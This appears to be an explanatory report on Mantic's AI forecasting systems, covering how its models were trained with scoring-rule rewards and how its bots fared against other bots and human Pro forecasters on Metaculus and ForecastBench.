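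Some outside evidence suggests that the research stage matters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, cites a survey of people who entered bots in a tournament in autumn 2025. Bots that used more research providers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42, though no single provider gave a significant advantage. The correlation probably overstates the benefit, because builders who pay for more sources may also take more care with the rest of their bots. The review estimates that building a good system around a language model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. That is a substantial lead, but a company must keep improving its system to maintain it.

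### Training a model to predict

Until the March experiment, Mantic had used general-purpose models from the large AI companies for the prediction stage. As far as it knew, nobody had trained these models specifically to forecast. In the experiment, Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast. Before this training, the model had performed worse than all the leading models in Mantic's comparison.

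Mantic used a language model to generate about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen by a given date. The questions covered August 2024 to December 2025. This was after gpt-oss-120b's training data ended, so Mantic knew the answers but the data didn't include them. The research agents prepared a prompt for each question in advance. The model then made eight forecasts per question, and training strengthened the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the eight.

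Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was more stable than with the log score. It suggests this is because the Brier score has a limited range, which stops one very bad forecast from outweighing the rest. Scoring probabilities also gives the model more to learn from than marking each answer right or wrong. The Brier score can still rank the eight forecasts for a question when they all lean towards yes, whereas right-or-wrong marking would treat them as equal.

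Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus bot tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. Its average baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster would score 38.6 by always giving the correct outcome a probability of about 65%, and 45.8 by giving it about 69%. Most of the events in such tournaments don't happen, and Mantic calculated that a forecast of 18.8% on every question, the share that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, which is the fair starting point for judging the gain.

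Training helped much less when Mantic took away the research and the tools for building mixture models. It raised the score by only 3 points, and the score never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model had achieved with the research and tools. So the system around the model contributed more than the training did. Mantic removed the research and the tools together, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

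The trained model was also useful in combination with others. Averaging several forecasts usually beats relying on one, provided that the forecasters are accurate and don't all make the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 made similar predictions, so combining them gained little. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, followed by the trained model. Mantic seems to have chosen and scored this combination on the same questions, which would make it look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

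Training could also have revealed some of the test answers. Mantic kept the test questions out of the training set, but many training questions concerned events later in 2025 than the test, so the model could have learned relevant facts about the second half of the year. Rewarding forecasts is a slow way to teach a model facts, so the effect may well be small, but Mantic doesn't address it. A test on questions from after December 2025 would have ruled it out. Mantic considered a later tournament, from autumn 2025, but rejected it because its questions did less to separate strong forecasters from weak ones.

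### An agent that does its own research

In the March experiment, training could improve only the prediction stage, because other agents had already done the research. In November 2026 Mantic announced a single agent trained to do both the research and the prediction. The agent searches for information, runs calculations and submits a probability distribution, and its reward depends on the final forecast. Mantic describes the agent in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026).

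The agent is a trained version of Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines launched on 5 November. At launch, customers could use and train the model through Tinker but couldn't download it, which is a form of structured access. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testers had finished checking the model's safety, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

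Mantic needed far more questions than forecasting sites could supply. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved in 2026 on Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Removing duplicates left 304,000, dropping sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600, and removing low-quality questions, such as how many views a video would get, left about 3,900. Mantic had language models write 45,000 more from news reports. One example was how many vessels would still be in the Persian Gulf, according to the latest report from Japan's foreign ministry as of 30 June 2026. Numerical questions give a model more feedback than yes-or-no questions, which it can easily get right for bad reasons. The agent's scores also improved on questions from the public sites during training, so it wasn't just learning the quirks of the model-written questions.

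An agent that can search the web will find the answer to any question about the past, so Mantic's tools return only information that was available when the question was asked, such as the news, economic figures and Wikipedia pages of that date. During training, thousands of copies of the agent search at once. At the speeds that outside data services allow, the training run would have taken about nine years, so Mantic keeps its own copies of the data, including every past version of every Wikipedia page.

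These tools can't hide what the model already knows. Inkling 2 Small's knowledge runs to 15 September 2026, so its original training data may have included the answer to the question about the vessels. Training on such questions could reward the model for recalling answers instead of predicting them. Mantic avoided this problem in its final test by using only forecasts made after 15 September.

The reward was harder to design, because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Mantic illustrates this with a simulation that compares a forecast matching the true odds with an overconfident one. The overconfident forecast scored higher in 60% of 250 cases, even though the accurate one scored much better on average. A model that learns from one outcome at a time will often get rewarded for overconfidence.

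Mantic's solution blends two scores. One is the log score for what actually happened. The other is the score the forecast would get on average if a reference forecast were correct. A group of leading models makes the reference forecast using Mantic's system. Suppose the reference forecast for an event is 70%, and the event happens. Based on the outcome alone, a forecast of 95% scores 93 points on the baseline scale, and a forecast of 70% scores 49. But if the true chance were 70%, the 95% forecast would average −35 and the 70% forecast 12. With equal weight on each score, the 70% forecast wins by 30 to 29.

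Blending makes the reward less noisy, but it also passes on the reference forecast's errors. If the true chance is 90% and the reference forecast is 70%, a forecast of 80% earns the highest expected reward under an equal blend. The blended reward is therefore a proper scoring rule only where the reference is right. The agent also learns partly from the forecasts of stronger models, much as in distillation, which may help explain how a smaller model performed nearly as well as they did.

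In Mantic's own test, the agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, and each forecast cost one-fifteenth as much. The test used 200 numerical questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and Mantic's platform. Those are enough to show that the two are similarly accurate, but too few to settle which is better. All the forecasts date from after 15 September and Mantic published the results on 24 November, so no forecast was for more than about ten weeks ahead.

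Mantic also chose the questions and did the scoring. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the rival company FutureSearch says it develops its system on questions with known answers but relies on outside contests to judge it, because a company can't grade its own work in them. The same standard should apply to Mantic, whose bots also compete on Metaculus.

### The S&P 500 forecasts

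The lower cost matters because Mantic wants to forecast things that nobody would pay a person to study. Mantic estimates that the major prediction markets cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues. A team of human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer one question, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, while FutureSearch's agent answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. Even at that price, 100,000 forecasts would cost $800,000.

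Mantic used its new agent to make 100,000 forecasts. The agent forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. It made each forecast twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't.

These forecasts show that the agent can work on a large scale, but they aren't yet evidence that it is accurate, because most companies won't report full-year 2027 results until early 2028. Only half of the forecasts can ever be scored, since each scenario will either happen or not, and the forecast that assumed the other outcome can't be checked. If the scenario is an unlikely disaster, the forecast that assumes it is the one the customer cares about, and it will almost always go unscored.

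The difference between the two forecasts matters most to a business because it estimates how much the scenario would help or hurt. No outcome can confirm that estimate directly. An event may also coincide with low profits without causing them. For example, a recession might cause both a collapse in oil prices and lower company earnings. Astral Codex Ten points out that conditional prediction markets have never solved this problem, since they can pay out only on what happens. A user can instead ask an AI system for the causal effect, but has no sure way to grade the answer afterwards.

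The number of companies makes the evidence look stronger than it will be. If one of the scenarios happens, 500 companies will report results under it, but the same event will have affected them all, so a single misjudgment about how it would unfold could make hundreds of forecasts wrong. Mantic could learn more, and sooner, by forecasting the next quarter's results under many fairly likely scenarios, because many of them would happen.

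## Mantic's results against other bots and human forecasters

Mantic's public record comes mainly from two contests on Metaculus. The FutureEval bot tournament, called the AI Benchmark tournament until 2026, is only for bots. Metaculus also gives some of the questions to a team of Pro Forecasters (Pros) as a benchmark. It pays the Pros and selects them for their strong forecasting records. The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots.

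Both contests rank forecasters by relative accuracy, because raw accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A head-to-head score compares two forecasters or teams, and 0 means they did equally well. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 75% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or about +47. If the true probability were 75%, the bots would lose about 5 points per question on average.

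A peer score averages this comparison over everyone else who answered the question. It depends on the competition, so a score of 16 against a crowd of bots is not equivalent to 16 against the Pros.

### The bot tournament

In the Spring 2026 season, which ran from January to April, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. It ranks bots by their total peer score, so a bot that skips questions ranks lower. FutureSearch's bot came 41st because it answered only 51 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five.

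| Season | Bots | Mantic's result |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 4th in the prize list ($3,410) |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | Most prize money ($7,685) |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | In the top ten on the questions that only bots answered |
| Fall 2025 | 134 | Not confirmed |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 4th |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | Not confirmed |

Mantic won the top prize in early 2025, as it claims. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* lists it first, more than $2,000 ahead of the next competitor. But one of Metaculus' own bots, using OpenAI's o1 model, topped the leaderboard, ahead of every competitor's bot. Metaculus' bots are simple programs that search the news once, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers.

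That had changed a year later. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second in Q2 2025, 14th in Fall 2025 and 18th in Spring 2026, while Mantic came fourth. So the specialised systems have overtaken the simple ones, and Mantic is among the leaders.

Mantic's rank among those leaders is less certain. Its average peer score in Spring 2026 was 16.0, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) of 11.7 to 20.3. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9, with an interval of 15.2 to 22.6. Metaculus concluded that the results weren't enough to rank any of the top ten bots above another. Hobbyists built seven of those ten, including two of the top three. Mantic has investors and a research staff, but this season's results give no sign that these put it ahead of the best hobbyists.

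### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup is a smaller contest, with about fifty questions a season. The spring 2026 questions included who would win Nepal's election and whether the United States would attack Iran.

| Season | Mantic's place | Entrants | Entrants who answered more than 75% of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 8th | About 550 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 4th | About 540 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Between 4th and 10th | More than 1,100 | 54 |
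| Summer 2026 | 1st or 2nd | More than 600 | Not confirmed |

Mantic finished eighth in Summer 2025, in about the top sixth of the 51 entrants who answered most of the questions. Comparing it with all 550 or so entrants overstates the result, because most of them answered only a few questions and could not build up a high total that way. In Fall 2025 Mantic finished fourth, in roughly the top tenth of the entrants who answered most of the questions.

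In the Spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen, a rival forecasting company, came third. Astral Codex Ten reports that Mantic also finished in the top ten, and that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the next Cup. On 20 August, with that next Cup still running, Mantic was fifth, behind two other bots and two people, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

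AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the final ranking and that no AI had won the Cup before. One of the two systems was Mantic's. A Russian-language article, Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), reports that Mantic won, ahead of 676 people. However, an AI agent wrote the article, and its headline wrongly calls all 676 people superforecasters, so it is weak evidence that Mantic came first rather than second.

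On 18 September Mantic announced $25 million from investors led by Radical Ventures, according to Eclibra. The investors included Thinking Machines Lab, which had published Mantic's accounts of its training experiments.

Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. By July, only two of the ten leading people from the spring Cup were also in the top ten of the summer one, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Mantic's consistency is therefore better evidence of skill than any one of its placings. If it were as good as the average regular entrant, it would have about a one in five chance of reaching the top ten in a given season, and about a one in 600 chance of doing so four times in a row. Mantic is very likely better than the typical serious entrant, but its record doesn't show that it is better than the best people.

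### Ten bots against ten Pros

The comparison with the Pros is a stricter test, because both sides answer every question under set conditions. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by ranking them on the questions the Pros don't see, so that it doesn't pick bots that happened to do well on the questions used in the comparison. It then combines the ten bots' forecasts, usually by taking the median, and does the same with the forecasts of the ten Pros. In Spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see.

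| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6, as implied by the reported p-value |

An average of −20 is a large gap. It means that when the Pros gave the right answer a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it 69%.

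The early figures don't show a clear trend, partly because the contest kept changing. Metaculus notes that the bot "team" in Q4 2024 was a single bot. Q1 2025 introduced numerical and multiple-choice questions, both of which bots found difficult. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reported the widest gap up to then. The Pros were also improving, and some told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had.

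The change between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 is too big to explain this way. The teams also began to agree much more closely, with fewer bot forecasts far from the Pros'. Each season had just under 100 scored questions, yet the interval shrank by more than half, which implies that the standard deviation of the scores fell from about 42 points to about 18.

In Spring 2026 the Pros still had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average difference in score was close to zero. Bots led by 3.5 points on numerical questions, of which there were only 27, and trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Bots also have an advantage on numerical questions that is unrelated to forecasting skill, because they submit a probability curve as data, whereas people draw theirs by clicking on a screen. Some bot builders had raised their scores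 by putting all the probability on whole numbers when only a whole number was possible. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers this.

The summer 2026 result was again a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant change since the spring. The score is closer to zero but less precise, and is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

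Individual Pros have stayed ahead of individual bots for longer. All ten Pros beat every bot in Q2 2025, nine did in Spring 2026, and four did in Summer 2026, when Pros took six of the top ten places. Part of the bot team's strength therefore comes from combining forecasts. In Spring 2026 the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25. Adding weaker bots doesn't help. In Summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

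Mantic did worse on the Pros' questions than in the bot tournament as a whole. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually on the 99 questions they shared in Spring 2026, Mantic came 19th, behind all ten Pros and eight other bots. Its average peer score was 12.9, while the Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3.

### Shevlane's forecast of November 2025

These results make it possible to score Shevlane's forecast that within a few months it would no longer be clear that human professionals were better forecasters.

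Shevlane's prediction came true for the leading bots as a group, in about the time he had said. The bot team tied with the Pros on the Spring 2026 questions, which opened in January and had resolved by the end of May. People outside Metaculus could not easily have known this until September, when Wilson (2026) published the result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

The forecast was too early for Mantic on its own. In Spring 2026, the ten Pros' average peer scores had a mean of 22.6, above the top of Mantic's interval (21.1), so it was still fairly clear that Mantic trailed a typical Pro. By the summer, six of the ten Pros had at least one bot ahead of them, and Mantic had finished above every person in the Cup. The best single systems were then no longer clearly worse than the Pros, but six to nine months is longer than "a few" months usually means.

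The forecast was also easier to meet than it sounds, because "no longer clear" requires only a tie, and a test with too few questions will produce a tie between almost any two forecasters. The Spring 2026 test was more informative than that, since its interval rules out a Pro lead of more than about 5 points, a quarter of the gap a year earlier.

De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, changed his mind in August 2026. He now works with Preseen, so he has a stake, but his explanation is plausible. He thinks judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time to do. An AI agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election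 board.

It is still unclear whether AI can meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, which is a stronger claim than Shevlane's. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that superhuman AI is not close, predicted that AI would not, particularly when the people work in teams. They think chance limits how accurate anyone can be in this field and that good forecasters are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten points out that their prediction should become testable within a year or two. So far the bots have caught up with the Pros as a team but have not passed them. This fits the prediction, but it would also fit continuing improvement that has only just reached the human level.

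### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it announced a result much like Metaculus's in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By October the best AI agents scored 68.9 and the median superforecast scored 68.5, according to Eclibra.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disagrees. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, mainly objects to the questions. ForecastBench separates questions that a data series can answer from "market questions", which are supposed to need more judgment. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment objects that sports databases and climate records settle such questions,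 while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data.

Its other objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts were nearly identical to those prices, with a correlation of 0.994. A system that copies the market will be as accurate as the market, but won't be much use to a client whose question has no market.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its point about the questions is sound. When bots and humans can both look up most of the answer, both will do well, so a tie is little evidence of how they compare on harder questions. The evidence of copying is weaker because it comes from GPT-4.5, an old model, and Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the current leaders copy too.

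The bot tournament's questions cover geopolitics, elections and law as well as statistics, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. This matters because the Metaculus crowd's forecast would have placed second among the bots in Q4 2024, according to Metaculus, so a bot with access to it could have done well without any forecasting skill. Bots that search the web can still find prices on Polymarket or Kalshi if either has a similar question. The Pros can do this too, and top forecasters already use AI for research, so the tournament doesn't compare unaided people with unaided machines.

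None of these tests covers long-range forecasts. Questions in the bot tournament resolve within months, and those in ForecastBench within a year at most. For longer-range questions, the only available check is whether forecasters agree. Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040 and got 7% from FutureSearch, 8.8% from Preseen and 5–10% from a human superforecaster. Nobody will know until 2040 whether these forecasts were right, and they could all be wrong for the same reason.

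The contests also leave out conditional questions ("if this happens, what follows?"), such as those in Mantic's 50 scenarios for the S&P 500. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and lists conditional forecasts first among the abilities researchers still have to test. He also estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, Mantic's contest results will soon be a weaker reason for customers to pay for its system instead of a general one.

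### Evidence from outside Metaculus's contests

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of experts and the Metaculus community in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which also includes the AI forecasters' reasoning. Its questions are closer to the political ones that Good Judgment wants tested, but the comparison doesn't yet show who is more accurate. The experts' forecasts cover only six of the main events, and the forecasts date from different days, so a later one may look better because the forecaster had read more news.

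Prediction markets are hard to beat because their prices combine the views of people who lose money when they are wrong. The evidence on whether AI can beat them is mixed. A founder of Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already made the easiest profits and others with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. That suggests the profits came from neglected markets with poor prices. Eclibra reports that in busy markets, the models that match superforecasters on ForecastBench still do worse than the consensus price. If thousands of people are already betting on a question, a customer may therefore do better to look up the price than to buy a forecast.
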